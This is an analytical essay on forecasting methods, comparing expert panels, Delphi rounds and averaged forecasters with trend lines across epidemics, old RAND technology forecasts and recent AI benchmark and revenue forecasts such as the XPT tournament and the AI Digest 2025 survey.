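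Experts may be more useful when they supply an input to a formula. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues tested in 2024. Experts rated how complex a technology's components are and how much each installation needs customising. The researchers then used the record of similar technologies to convert these ratings into rates of cost reduction. For solar photovoltaics, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. The researchers already knew these costs, so the result is weaker evidence than a successful forecast. Still, the experts were answering a question about engineering, which they know, and a formula was used to calculate growth.

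### Averaged forecasters in epidemics

Epidemics have many more turning points than technology does, and their outcomes are known within weeks. For *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (2022), Bosse, Abbott and colleagues collected weekly forecasts from October 2020 to March 2021. Volunteers and researchers, typically six for each forecast, submitted their predictions through a web application, and the organisers took a simple average. The participants did not discuss their forecasts, so they were not a panel.

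The main comparison was with a combination of about five models from other research teams. The table shows errors two weeks ahead as a multiple of that combination's error, so lower is better. The error measure extends absolute error to forecasts given as ranges.

| Forecast | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Combined models | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Averaged people | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| A model that continues the latest growth rate | 1.40 | 1.79 |

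In November 2020, Covid-19 cases in Germany stopped rising and began to fall. Every method missed the turn and forecast far too many cases, and the model that continued the latest growth rate overshot most. The human forecasters then adapted fastest, possibly because they knew that the government had announced a partial lockdown on 2 November and tightened the criteria for testing on 11 November. But they knew about the lockdown before cases peaked and still failed to forecast the peak. In December, when cases rose again, all the methods underestimated the growth.

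People did worse at predicting deaths because deaths follow cases after a delay. A model can calculate coming deaths from past cases, while people have to guess at the relationship. When an early indicator is available as data, a formula can usually use it better than a group of people can.

The people were also badly overconfident. Their 90% ranges for cases contained the true number only 55% of the time two weeks ahead and 38% four weeks ahead. Most people dropped out after one forecast, and the only two who took part every week had helped write the study.

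In *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (2024), Bosse, Abbott and colleagues repeated the test over 13 weeks in the summer of 2021, while the British government was lifting restrictions. This time the people and the combined models performed about equally well on cases and deaths, though the ranking depended on how the researchers scored the forecasts. Some participants instead adjusted a model's estimate of how many others each infected person would infect, and a simulation turned their figure into cases and deaths. This worked about as well as direct forecasting for cases but less well for deaths.

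The same paper summarises two earlier comparisons. McAndrew and colleagues found that averaged human forecasts of COVID-19 in the United States matched the combined models on cases and did worse on deaths. Farrow and colleagues found that people beat the models at predicting two American flu seasons but did worse than them on the 2014–15 outbreak of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease that was new to the Americas. Farrow and colleagues' results are the opposite of what we would expect if people's advantage lay in coping with the unfamiliar. Forecasters may have done well on flu because they had seen many flu seasons.

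A newer study, *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* (Munday, Rosello and colleagues, 2025), tested forecasts by people who were fighting the epidemic. The researchers interviewed 15 specialists during the last months of the 2018–2020 outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Eight worked for the World Health Organization, and about half of the interviews were with people who were in the outbreak area or had just left it. Each month the specialists estimated the probability that cases in particular health zones would exceed certain thresholds. The researchers compared the average of these estimates with forecasts from two models fitted to the previous 60 days of cases.

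Overall, the experts and the models performed similarly. In most months the models were better at predicting which zones would have at least two cases. The experts did much better in March 2020, when the outbreak was ending and no zone reported a case. Only one expert gave any zone more than a 50% chance of two or more cases, whereas the models' forecasts still partly reflected infections from January and February. The experts were in contact with the response, so they probably knew it was working before this was clear from the case counts.

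The experts also missed a surge. In January, they gave the zone of Beni an average probability of 0% of reaching 20 cases, but it had 22. Their most popular choices for new flare-ups in zones outside the main list were wrong. For December, seven of ten experts named Oicha and five named Komanda, but neither reached two cases. Only two experts named each of the two zones that did, Butembo and Katwa. An average or a median would have hidden those warnings.

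### Experts who talk about something new

All the forecasters described so far worked separately. Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014), in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, tested a panel, though on questions with no past trend. An EU government was introducing two schemes, one to subsidise laptops for students and the other to teach parents about internet safety. Experts forecast five results, such as the percentage of eligible students who would buy a laptop.

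Twenty experts used unaided judgment. Another twenty recalled similar schemes before forecasting, a method called semi-structured analogies. Ten took part in a two-round Delphi. Five met in a restaurant with a facilitator, where they recalled analogies individually and then discussed them until they agreed on a forecast. The last column gives the average error of the same people before they exchanged views, recalculated from the published errors.

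| Method | Experts | Published error | Error before the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgment | 20 | 95.0% | – |
| Semi-structured analogies | 20 | 87.0% | – |
| Delphi | 10 | 69.4% | 76.1% |
| Face-to-face group | 5 | 43.3% | 64.5% |

The five people in the face-to-face group, all with high expertise, were already much more accurate than those using unaided judgment before they spoke. Discussion therefore explains at most part of why the group's published error was less than half that of unaided judgment. About three-quarters of Delphi's advantage over unaided judgment also existed before its participants saw any feedback.

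The comparison also favours the face-to-face group because its figure is the error of one agreed forecast, while the other figures average the errors of individuals. Individual errors partly cancel when forecasts are combined, so the Delphi panel's combined forecast could have had an error well below 69.4%.

Discussion probably helped because the group could draw on more past cases. Together its members recalled three analogies for the laptop scheme and four for the parents' scheme, while experts working alone recalled about one each. A panel considering a possible regime change in AI could likewise collect earlier cases in which growth in some technology sped up or stalled. But this evidence comes from one group of five people and one Delphi panel, answering five questions. Even the best method was off by a factor of two on the last question, the share of parents who would take up subsidised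 broadband. The answer was 15%, and the group's forecast missed by 15 percentage points.

### When a panel can see the break coming

These studies favour human judgment mainly when people know of a cause that has not yet shown up in the data. The Ebola specialists could see the response containing the outbreak, and the COVID-19 forecasters knew about the lockdown. The participants in the artificial-series experiments had no such knowledge, and the energy experts apparently underestimated how much policy and markets would change their field. People without such knowledge must detect a break from the same data the formula uses, so they react late or mistake noise for a break.

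Even when people know the cause, they can get the timing wrong, as the COVID-19 forecasters did during the lockdown. Trend impact analysis at least makes panelists estimate the timing separately.

Some causes of a break in an AI trend would show up early in data such as chip orders or electricity connections. The results on COVID-19 deaths suggest putting such data into a model and using the panel to judge factors that nobody has measured.

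### The cost of false alarms

A panel that foresees most breaks can still make forecasts worse. The invented trend line from earlier rises from 10 hours to 80 in a year. In one year out of ten, the doubling time halves at the start of the year, and the horizon reaches 640 hours. A panel forecasts 640 hours in 70% of the years with such a break. It also forecasts 640 hours in 20% of ordinary years, because a few impressive models look like the start of a break.

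Over 100 such years, the results are as follows.

| Panel's forecast | 10 years with a break | 90 ordinary years |
|---|---|---|
| 640 hours | 7 correct | 18 false alarms |
| 80 hours | 3 missed breaks | 72 correct |

Each false alarm or missed break is an error of three doublings. The panel makes 21 such errors and the trend line only 10, although the trend line misses every break. Because breaks are rare, a modest rate of false alarms in ordinary years outweighs the seven breaks the panel catches. To make fewer errors than the trend line, the panel would have to raise false alarms in fewer than 8% of ordinary years while catching 70% of the breaks.

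Twelve of the 15 Ebola experts overestimated how many zones would have at least two cases. On average, the experts gave the zone of Mandima a 72% chance in December, and it had none. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.52, about twice as bad as a forecast of 50%. They still treated Mandima as high-risk in January, and it again had no cases.

Whether false alarms matter more than missed breaks depends on how people use the forecast. In the Ebola response, a false alarm might send a team to a zone that did not need one, while a missed flare-up could lead to deaths. In the AI example, the panel's warnings prevent seven missed breaks but add 18 false alarms, so they are worth having if a missed break does more than about 2.6 times as much harm as a false alarm. A company that could install safeguards early at little expense would want this panel, even though its forecasts are less accurate than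 the trend line. A funder that has to cancel other projects whenever the panel raises an alarm might not want it.

The organiser can serve both users by reporting a probability instead of replacing one number with another. Only 7 of the panel's 25 warnings are right, so the chance of a break is 28% after a warning and 4% without one. The forecast after a warning should be a 72% chance of about 80 hours and a 28% chance of about 640 hours. This keeps the median on the trend line and still shows the company that the risk is much higher than usual. Calculating these probabilities requires a record of the panel's earlier warnings, including the false alarms.

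## Old Delphi forecasts of technology and AI

Sales forecasts can be checked within a month and epidemic forecasts within weeks, but forecasting when AI will match human ability often means predicting decades ahead. Only panels from the 1960s and 1970s are old enough for us to check forecasts that far ahead.

### Six panels at RAND

The best-documented example is RAND's first long-range Delphi, the source of the population question described earlier. For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one of four questionnaires sent about two months apart. Just over half of the 82 were RAND staff or consultants. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons, and each averaged 14 or 15 replies per round.

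The panels on science, automation, space and weapons mostly estimated dates. In the second round, each science panelist gave the probability that a development would arrive in each of several periods. The researchers used these probabilities to work out the year by which each panelist gave the development an even chance, then took the median and quartiles of those years. In the last two rounds, they sent back selected items on which the panel still disagreed, along with reasons, as they had for the population question.

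The table shows how three answers moved. The years in brackets are the lower and upper quartiles.

| Development | Second round | Third round | Fourth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting some inherited defects by altering genes | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1990–2010) |
| Widespread, accepted use of drugs that change personality | 2050 (1984–2050) | 2000 (1980–2033) | 1983 (1980–2000) |
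| A machine that scores above 150 on standard IQ tests | Different question | 1995 (1985–2025) | 1990 (1984–2000) |

Across all the repeated questions, the final interquartile range was typically five-eighths as wide as the first. Some of the narrowing came from better questions, since Gordon and Helmer reworded many items between rounds. They could only guess why the median for personality drugs moved 67 years, because of the rewording and because some panelists left while others joined. The median kept moving earlier even after the panel had read a minority's argument that the drugs would take 50 years or more.

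The gene forecast turned out well. In 2000, French doctors reported the first clear success of gene therapy against an inherited immune deficiency.

The panel's forecast for the IQ machine became less accurate as its members converged. The second round had asked when computers would become the most significant source of intelligence on earth, which nobody could have scored, and the question about the IQ machine that replaced it was much better. In the third round, a quarter of the panel expected the machine in 2025 or later, but by the fourth the upper quartile had dropped to 2000. Between those rounds, Gordon and Helmer had specified that the machine only had to respond to printed English questions, possibly with diagrams, which may have made the task look easier. Machines that could do this well arrived in the 2020s, so the later dates that dropped out of the interquartile range were more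 accurate than those that remained.

Gordon and Helmer also found that when the median date for an event was x years away, the middle half of the answers ran on average from about two-thirds of x to five-thirds of x. Panelists typically put their 90% date 1.8 times as far away as their 50% date. For the IQ machine, whose median date was 26 years away, these ratios give a middle half from 1981 to 2007 and a 90% date of about 2011, so even the panels' usual margins would have been too narrow.

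### What happened to the automation panel's dates

The report's chart lists 25 developments in automation in order of their median dates. Elsewhere, the report gives exact dates for some of them, so the median for an undated item lies between those of the nearest dated items before and after it. The table covers ten items on computing and its effects.

| Prediction | Panel's median (middle half) | Outcome |
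|---|---|---|
| Stores linked directly to banks to check credit and record sales | 1974–1979 | Roughly on time: electronic card approval began in the 1970s and spread through shops in the 1980s |
| Automated searches for legal information | 1974–1979 | Right: the Lexis service opened in 1973 |
| Automatic translation with correct grammar | 1974–1979 | About 40 years late |
| Office automation that displaces 25% of the workforce | 1974–1979 | Wrong: office employment was still growing in the 1980s |
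| Widespread automatic decision-making by management, for industrial and national planning | 1979 (1977–1997) | Too vague to score |
| Widespread robots for refuse collection, housework and sewer inspection | 1979–1990 | Wrong: even robot vacuum cleaners became common only in the 2000s |
| A machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 (1984–2000) | At least 30 years late |
| A universal language that grows out of automated communication | 1990–2010 | Has not happened |
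| People extending their intelligence through a direct link between brain and computer | 2010 (1985–2600) | Only experimental implants so far |
| International agreements that guarantee everyone an economic minimum | 2024 (2018–2100) | Has not happened |

These are even-chance dates, so about half of the events should have happened by then. Two of the nine that can be scored did, and one of those was only roughly on time. The ten items are not a random sample, but many of the other 15, such as "education becoming a respectable leisure pastime", are no easier to judge.

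*How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), a short RAND article, lists automated translators among the predictions that came true. That is fair if the date is ignored, but a government that had planned for them in the late 1970s would have waited four decades. In 1966, two years after the forecast, a US advisory committee concluded that there was no immediate prospect of machine translation of general scientific text. The US government then cancelled its funding for translation projects.

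### Two trends: population and space

Like the AI panels, the population panel predicted that a steep growth trend would slow. Its whole interquartile range lay below the curve that Gordon and Helmer drew by extending past growth. The comparison below uses a simpler trend line, which continues the early-1960s growth rate of about 2% a year. Figures are in billions of people.

| Year | Panel's median | Growth continued at 2% a year | Actual |
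|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 4.3 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| 2000 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.1 |

The trend line was much closer in both years. The panel was right that growth would slow, but expected this too early. It forecast 8 billion people for 2100, and the world reached that number in 2022. The trend line also fails in the longer run, giving 10.8 billion for 2026, when the actual figure is about 8.3 billion. A panel can correctly predict that growth will slow and still be less accurate than the trend line for more than 35 years.

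The space panel, by contrast, expected too much too soon. Gordon and Helmer's summary of the forecasts includes a permanent Moon base and crewed flights past Mars and Venus by 1984, and a crewed landing on Mars by 2000. None of this happened, and nobody has been to the Moon's surface since 1972. The panelists agreed closely on dates in the next 15 years, which Gordon and Helmer attributed to the firm timetable that space specialists expected to keep. That timetable depended on money and political will that ran out soon after the first Moon landing. Because the panelists all knew the same plan, their agreement was not evidence that governments would keep paying for it.

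These two cases do not establish that panels are worse than trends. Of the six subjects, only population has a simple curve to compare against, and a forecast covering many years still counts as one test.

### What the 1964 study could not see

Gordon and Helmer told the science panel in the first questionnaire that a study based on extrapolating current technology almost unavoidably leaves out "discontinuous state-of-the-art advances". To address this, they asked for inventions that the world urgently needed and that seemed feasible within 50 years, on the principle that necessity is the mother of invention.

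This helps only with breakthroughs that people already want and can describe. Fusion power and general immunisation against disease were easy to name in 1964 because the need was obvious. Gordon and Helmer acknowledged in their introduction that such a study "cannot hope to uncover the unexpected". It could only narrow down the dates of developments people could already extrapolate from the present.

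Panelists sometimes named the right technology, but it was missing from the final results. The automation panel's second questionnaire included high-speed personal computers for the pocket, but they are not among the 25 items in the final chart. Gordon and Helmer later partly accepted the objection that reporting medians favours the majority over the "far-out predictor", who may be right. They thought they should have pressed harder for the minority's reasons and kept some items that they had dropped early, even if that meant another round.

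Unexpected developments can also come from outside the subject. For the space panel to foresee that governments would lose interest, someone would have had to ask what could stop the programme, as forecasters do in trend impact analysis. Listing inventions and estimating a date for each would not have revealed that risk.

### AI researchers in the early 1970s

Nine years later, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, ran a Delphi with AI experts. They divided the field into areas and described hypothetical products that might come from each. The experts then estimated when each product would exist as a prototype and when it would be on sale, and judged how feasible and desirable its uses would be.

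Asking for two dates was an improvement on Gordon and Helmer's 1964 study. They had admitted that some of their questions asked for a specific date when the development would be gradual. A robot may work in a laboratory decades before people can buy one, and separate dates let a scorer see whether a panel misjudged the research or the market. Even when a question names a product, the scorer still has to know how well it must work.

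A poll from the previous year put a broader question to 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. It was apparently a one-round survey, not a Delphi. Michie (1973) reported the results in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* only as a sample of opinion, because there was no objective basis for forecasting AI.

The respondents estimated when a computing system would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that 27% said within 20 years, 32% said between 20 and 50 years and 42% said more than 50 years. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, notes in its summary *Michie Survey* that Michie gave few details of the method and that it is unclear who ran the poll. When asked about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half of those who answered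 thought it negligible, and most of the others thought it substantial.

Anyone who chose 20 years was wrong, since 1992 passed without such a machine. The median answer is harder to score. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* treats it as 50 years, which points to 2022, but adds that the poll seems to have offered only about five options. Someone who expected 35 years may have rounded up. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, so a scorer who requires fluent conversation and good exam results could call the median answer nearly exact, while one who requires a machine that can do every job an adult can do would say it was too early.

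The 1972 forecasts can't be compared with a trend line, because researchers then had no measure of AI ability to extrapolate. The next expert survey on the question that Muehlhauser found is from 2005, so we have no survey data on how the field's opinion changed in the more than 30 years between them.

### Which forecasts people remember

The poll does not fit the common story that early AI researchers all expected thinking machines within a few years. Muehlhauser did find optimism in the 1950s and 1960s. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would be improving themselves explosively by 1978. By 1970 he had moved his forecast back 16 years, expecting an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years.

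But later writers exaggerated some of the best-known examples. They often quote the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's 1960 prediction that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep their advantage in some areas, including some service jobs and work that needs flexible handling of rough surroundings, so Muehlhauser doubts that he meant a machine with general human ability. In 1970 the magazine *Life* quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as expecting human-level intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and the article contained other plain errors.

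AI Impacts points out that 63 people answered Michie's question, while a widely used collection of AI predictions contains only 11 others from before 1980. The field's reputation for wild optimism therefore comes from a few prominent people whose boldest statements were the most quotable. A panel's median is less quotable, but it is better evidence of what researchers believed.

Retelling can also make forecasters look more accurate than they were. Bauman writes that one panelist in the 1964 study predicted control of gravity, but Gordon and Helmer list it among the developments that the median panelist expected by 2100, and they were surprised that the panel had not rejected it. Luu, who compares the records of well-known futurists, notes that people often repeat the inventor Ray Kurzweil's claim to have been 86% accurate. One defence of the figure counts 127 of 147 predictions as correct,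 including 12 that were off by a year or two. Without those 12, the score would be 78%.

### Scoring a whole list

Scoring every forecast in a list guards against selective memory. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, describes how Richard Albright did this by asking eight experts to rate 100 technology forecasts from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. The scale ran from 1 (a remarkable success) to 5 (absurd). Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better, and about 45 of the 100 met that standard. "Pervasive business use of computers" was among the four best-rated forecasts, and two of the four worst-rated were about human hibernation.

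Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these forecasts. Muehlhauser concluded that they expected that many to come true, though he also considered a milder reading. If they gave each forecast a 90% chance and 45% succeeded, their Brier score was about 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

The judges disagreed most about vague forecasts, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit", so the 45% depends partly on how generously they read them. There is also no 1967 poll on the same 100 items, so nobody can tell whether a well-read engineer would have done as well. The book was not a Delphi, so its record is little evidence of whether feedback between experts would have helped.

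The 1964 panels have the same gaps and one more. Gordon and Helmer reported all the final medians but no simple average of separate answers to identical questions, because the wording kept changing. We therefore can't separate the effect of the panel procedure from the effect of a clearer question. When Sackman complained in 1974 that Delphi forecasts went unchecked, ten years had passed since the study, and most of the dates it forecast were still in the future.

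These records can give a rough idea of the size of the errors. Experts in 1964 could be right about a named technology to within a few years, or wrong by 30 or 40. That matters for AI forecasts 20 years ahead, but much less for forecasts for next year, which rely less on guesses about future inventions.

Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts as one of the main weaknesses of AI forecasting today, because nobody can measure forecasters' calibration without resolved forecasts. Recent AI panels have begun to address this shortage by asking for forecasts of specific benchmark scores by specific dates.

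## AI panels scored against what happened

From June to October 2022, 169 people in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, asked 172 questions with dates from 2024 to 2100. By mid-2025, 38 of them had known answers, including several about how well AI systems would do on particular tests.

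### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, and 80 experts. According to Sarma and colleagues, a tournament that the US intelligence research agency IARPA sponsored from 2011 to 2015 showed that organisers can find superforecasters by scoring people's forecasts. Of the experts, 32 worked on AI, 15 on long-run risks in general, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear risks and 9 on climate. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives the totals as 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but the experts' fields add up to 80.

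Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes four stages:

1. Each participant forecast alone.
2. Participants joined online groups of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts. After a discussion they could submit new forecasts.
3. The organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group. The merged groups debated, and their members forecast again.
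4. Each group saw other groups' forecasts and discussions, and its members could revise their forecasts once more.

Participants made their estimates individually throughout, as in a nominal group, and the last stage resembles Delphi feedback. The first stage also gave the organisers a simple average to compare with all later results.

*The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that the institute offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, for correctly guessing what other participants would forecast, and for arguments that persuaded others. It chose these criteria because nobody could be paid for correctly forecasting human extinction.

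Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, but across many topics. The organisers asked each person to focus on at least 15 of the 59 questions (172 if each date and part is counted separately) and encouraged them to cover more. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster quoted in Astral Codex Ten, thought that having 59 questions spread the persuasion too thinly. He would have preferred to argue about a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. He also noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a small fraction of the participants.

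About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who signed up were already an unusual group. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI, while only 9% of the superforecasters had.

### Four tests that AI passed early

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to the results that occurred. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, and QuALITY is a set of questions about long texts. The last row refers to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

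| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. Treating each row as a yes-or-no question gives an average Brier score of about 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts, both far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

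One burst of progress in language models lifted all four scores, so the four misses are not separate pieces of evidence. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities for the four results gives about 1 in 32,000, and multiplying the experts' gives about 1 in 500, but these would be the chances of all four happening only if the results were independent. A forecaster who thought such a burst had a 2% chance could reasonably have given each result a low probability and then been wrong about all four at once.

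Other forecasts were also too low. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who tracked forecasts of benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, and the results fell in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions". In the XPT, the superforecasters' median estimate for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million. By mid-2023, as Astral Codex Ten noted, a leak had put the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 at $63 million.

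Timing explains some of this, because the XPT's participants last changed their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But when the institute went back to a few of them in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, most did not want to change their forecasts. The institute has since started a panel called LEAP that repeats its questions as AI develops.

According to McCluskey, the superforecasters were cautious partly because many of them suspected that recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments with AI. Their base rate was sensible, since people had overstated AI's prospects for decades. But it was drawn from past promises about AI, not from the recent history of benchmark scores, which the questions were about.

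### Hydrogen, carbon capture and a tie

The panel was too cautious on some questions but too optimistic about green technology, so an organiser could not have corrected its errors by raising every forecast of technical progress. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the median forecasts were 0.32 million tonnes a year from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The actual figure was 0.01 million tonnes, so these forecasts were too high by factors of 32 and 60.

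The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did on both the AI and the climate questions, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about hydrogen and carbon capture. Across questions in the experts' own fields, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and the Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant difference between any of the participant groups. An organiser who had looked at only one field would have concluded that one group forecast better than the other.

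Small, early-stage technologies may also be harder to forecast than benchmark scores. Carbon capture grows when someone pays for a plant, and announced plants do not always open. The 1964 space panel made a similar mistake when it treated a timetable as a forecast. AI laboratories, by contrast, were already spending heavily on better models, and many could try the same test within months of one another.

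### Medians against a trend line

The institute compared the participants with two formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither formula, but they did beat a sample of educated members of the public. The public sample scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is the distance between the 50th and the 3rd percentile.

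The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by roughly one standard deviation, equivalent to moving from the 50th percentile of participants to about the 84th. This did not require identifying the most accurate participants in advance. There was weak evidence that these combined forecasts beat the no-change formula and no evidence that they beat the trend.

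This is the most direct answer so far to whether panels improve on extrapolation. According to the institute, the formulas did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. A formula that assumes no change easily gets such questions right. The published comparison pools all 38 questions and does not show how trend extrapolation did on the AI questions alone. AI benchmark scores were rising fast, so the no-change formula must have done badly on them. Whether a trend line fitted in 2022 would have beaten the panel on MATH or the olympiad depends on which past scores an analyst would have used, and the olympiad had almost no past scores to extend.

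Participants' accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions also had close to zero correlation with each of their estimates of various risks by 2100. Modellers who put the tournament's long-range estimates into AI timeline models therefore cannot choose between participants' estimates based on their scores. Part of the reason is that people who disagreed about the distant future often agreed about the near one. According to the institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, participants agreed much more about near-term AI outcomes than about AI risks.

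Some questions that resolve in 2030 should separate the groups more clearly. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The question will have a clear answer, but that answer will depend on Bostrom's opinion as well as the state of AI.

### Whether the discussion helped

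Comparing the tournament's private first-stage forecasts with its final fourth-stage forecasts on the same questions would be a clean test of whether discussion made the panel more accurate. The institute's summary of its scoring instead compares kinds of forecaster and ways of combining forecasts, so it does not show whether discussion helped. The gain of one standard deviation came from taking a median, which requires no discussion, so a median of the first-stage forecasts might have been just as good.

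*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially moved the other's views during four months of discussion, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. This is indirect evidence that discussion could have had little effect on accuracy, since it hardly changed the forecasts. However, the result mainly concerns long-range threats. People might have moved more on a question about next year's benchmark score, where one member may know of a result that others have missed.

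Karger and colleagues find the lack of movement puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as a statistician would, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already thought. Forecasters have less reason to be careful about distant dates, because their errors will take longer to become public. In line with this, strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones. They also overestimated how much long-range AI risk other participants would forecast.

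Participants have offered more ordinary explanations. By the time superforecasters and experts met in the third stage, they had been working for months, and the organisers no longer required them to post in the discussions. One participant doubted that comment threads suited such complicated subjects and would have preferred calls. Another suspected that putting people into teams of superforecasters and experts made both sides more stubborn. If these accounts are right, the XPT tested one tiring form of discussion, and a short discussion of a single trend could go better.

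### A large survey without feedback

AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, ran a much simpler exercise for 2025. Around the start of the year, it invited its readers and followers to forecast where AI would stand by the end, and 421 people answered. There was no feedback round, so the survey's median is simply the median of their initial forecasts.

Epoch AI, which analysed the results with AI Digest and another forecasting group, describes the respondents as mostly junior. About 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and four in five of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The respondents had chosen to take part and were probably more confident of rapid progress than almost any other group an organiser could have found.

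The first five rows of the table are AI benchmarks. RE-Bench tests open-ended machine-learning research, where a score of 1 matches human experts. SWE-bench Verified tests software repairs, Cybench tests hacking, OSWorld tests computer use, and FrontierMath tests very difficult mathematics. Where two starting values appear, the second includes OpenAI's o3 model, whose scores became known around the time of the survey.

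| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 / 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% / 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% / 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

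The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. However, the RE-Bench result comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the benchmark's seven tasks, and other models might have scored higher if anyone had tested them.

Percentages near the top of a scale can make a large error look small, so it helps to compare the shares of tasks that the best AI had not solved. On Cybench, the median forecast was 38% unsolved and the result was 18%, so the forecast was off by a factor of two. On SWE-bench Verified, the forecast was 12% unsolved and the result was 19%, a factor of 1.6 in the other direction. The OSWorld forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. By this measure, the overestimate of AI performance on SWE-bench Verified was larger than the underestimate on OSWorld, although it looks smaller in the table.

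At most a few dozen respondents per question gave written reasons, but these help explain the misses. On Cybench, some argued that the benchmark was hard rather than extending the trend. Others thought companies would not report high hacking scores, to avoid scrutiny. Neither reason was the kind of specific knowledge that justifies departing from a trend.

### Why the revenue forecast was so low

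The survey's most striking failure was on revenue, partly because the question used an outdated figure. It gave current revenue as $4.7 billion, but OpenAI's share of that dated from August 2024. According to Epoch AI, the true total was about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024.

The median forecast of $16 billion is 3.4 times the figure in the question. The same growth from the more current figure of $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion. Measured in doublings, the outdated starting value accounts for just under half of the error. The rest came from growth that almost nobody expected. Many respondents extended earlier growth of two to three times a year, but revenue grew about 4.8 times.

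Extrapolating the trend would also have given a forecast far below the result, since three times $6.4 billion is $19.2 billion. The median forecast of the 421 respondents, most of them enthusiasts, was close to that figure.

In a discussion, a respondent who knew that the revenue figure was months old could have told the others, and they could have raised their forecasts by a known amount. Discussion probably would not have corrected the rest of the error, because nobody in the group seems to have had private knowledge that revenue would nearly quintuple. Discussion could also have helped with SWE-bench Verified, where some people started from 55% because AI Digest added the newer score only several weeks after opening the survey. Some respondents forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores for its seven tasks, and anyone who had worked out that ceiling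 could have pointed it out in a second round.

### Risk levels and biology

AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, and a 65% chance that the model autonomy rating would. Both happened. The respondents gave only a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, but it did. OpenAI dropped its fourth category, persuasion, so nobody could score that question.

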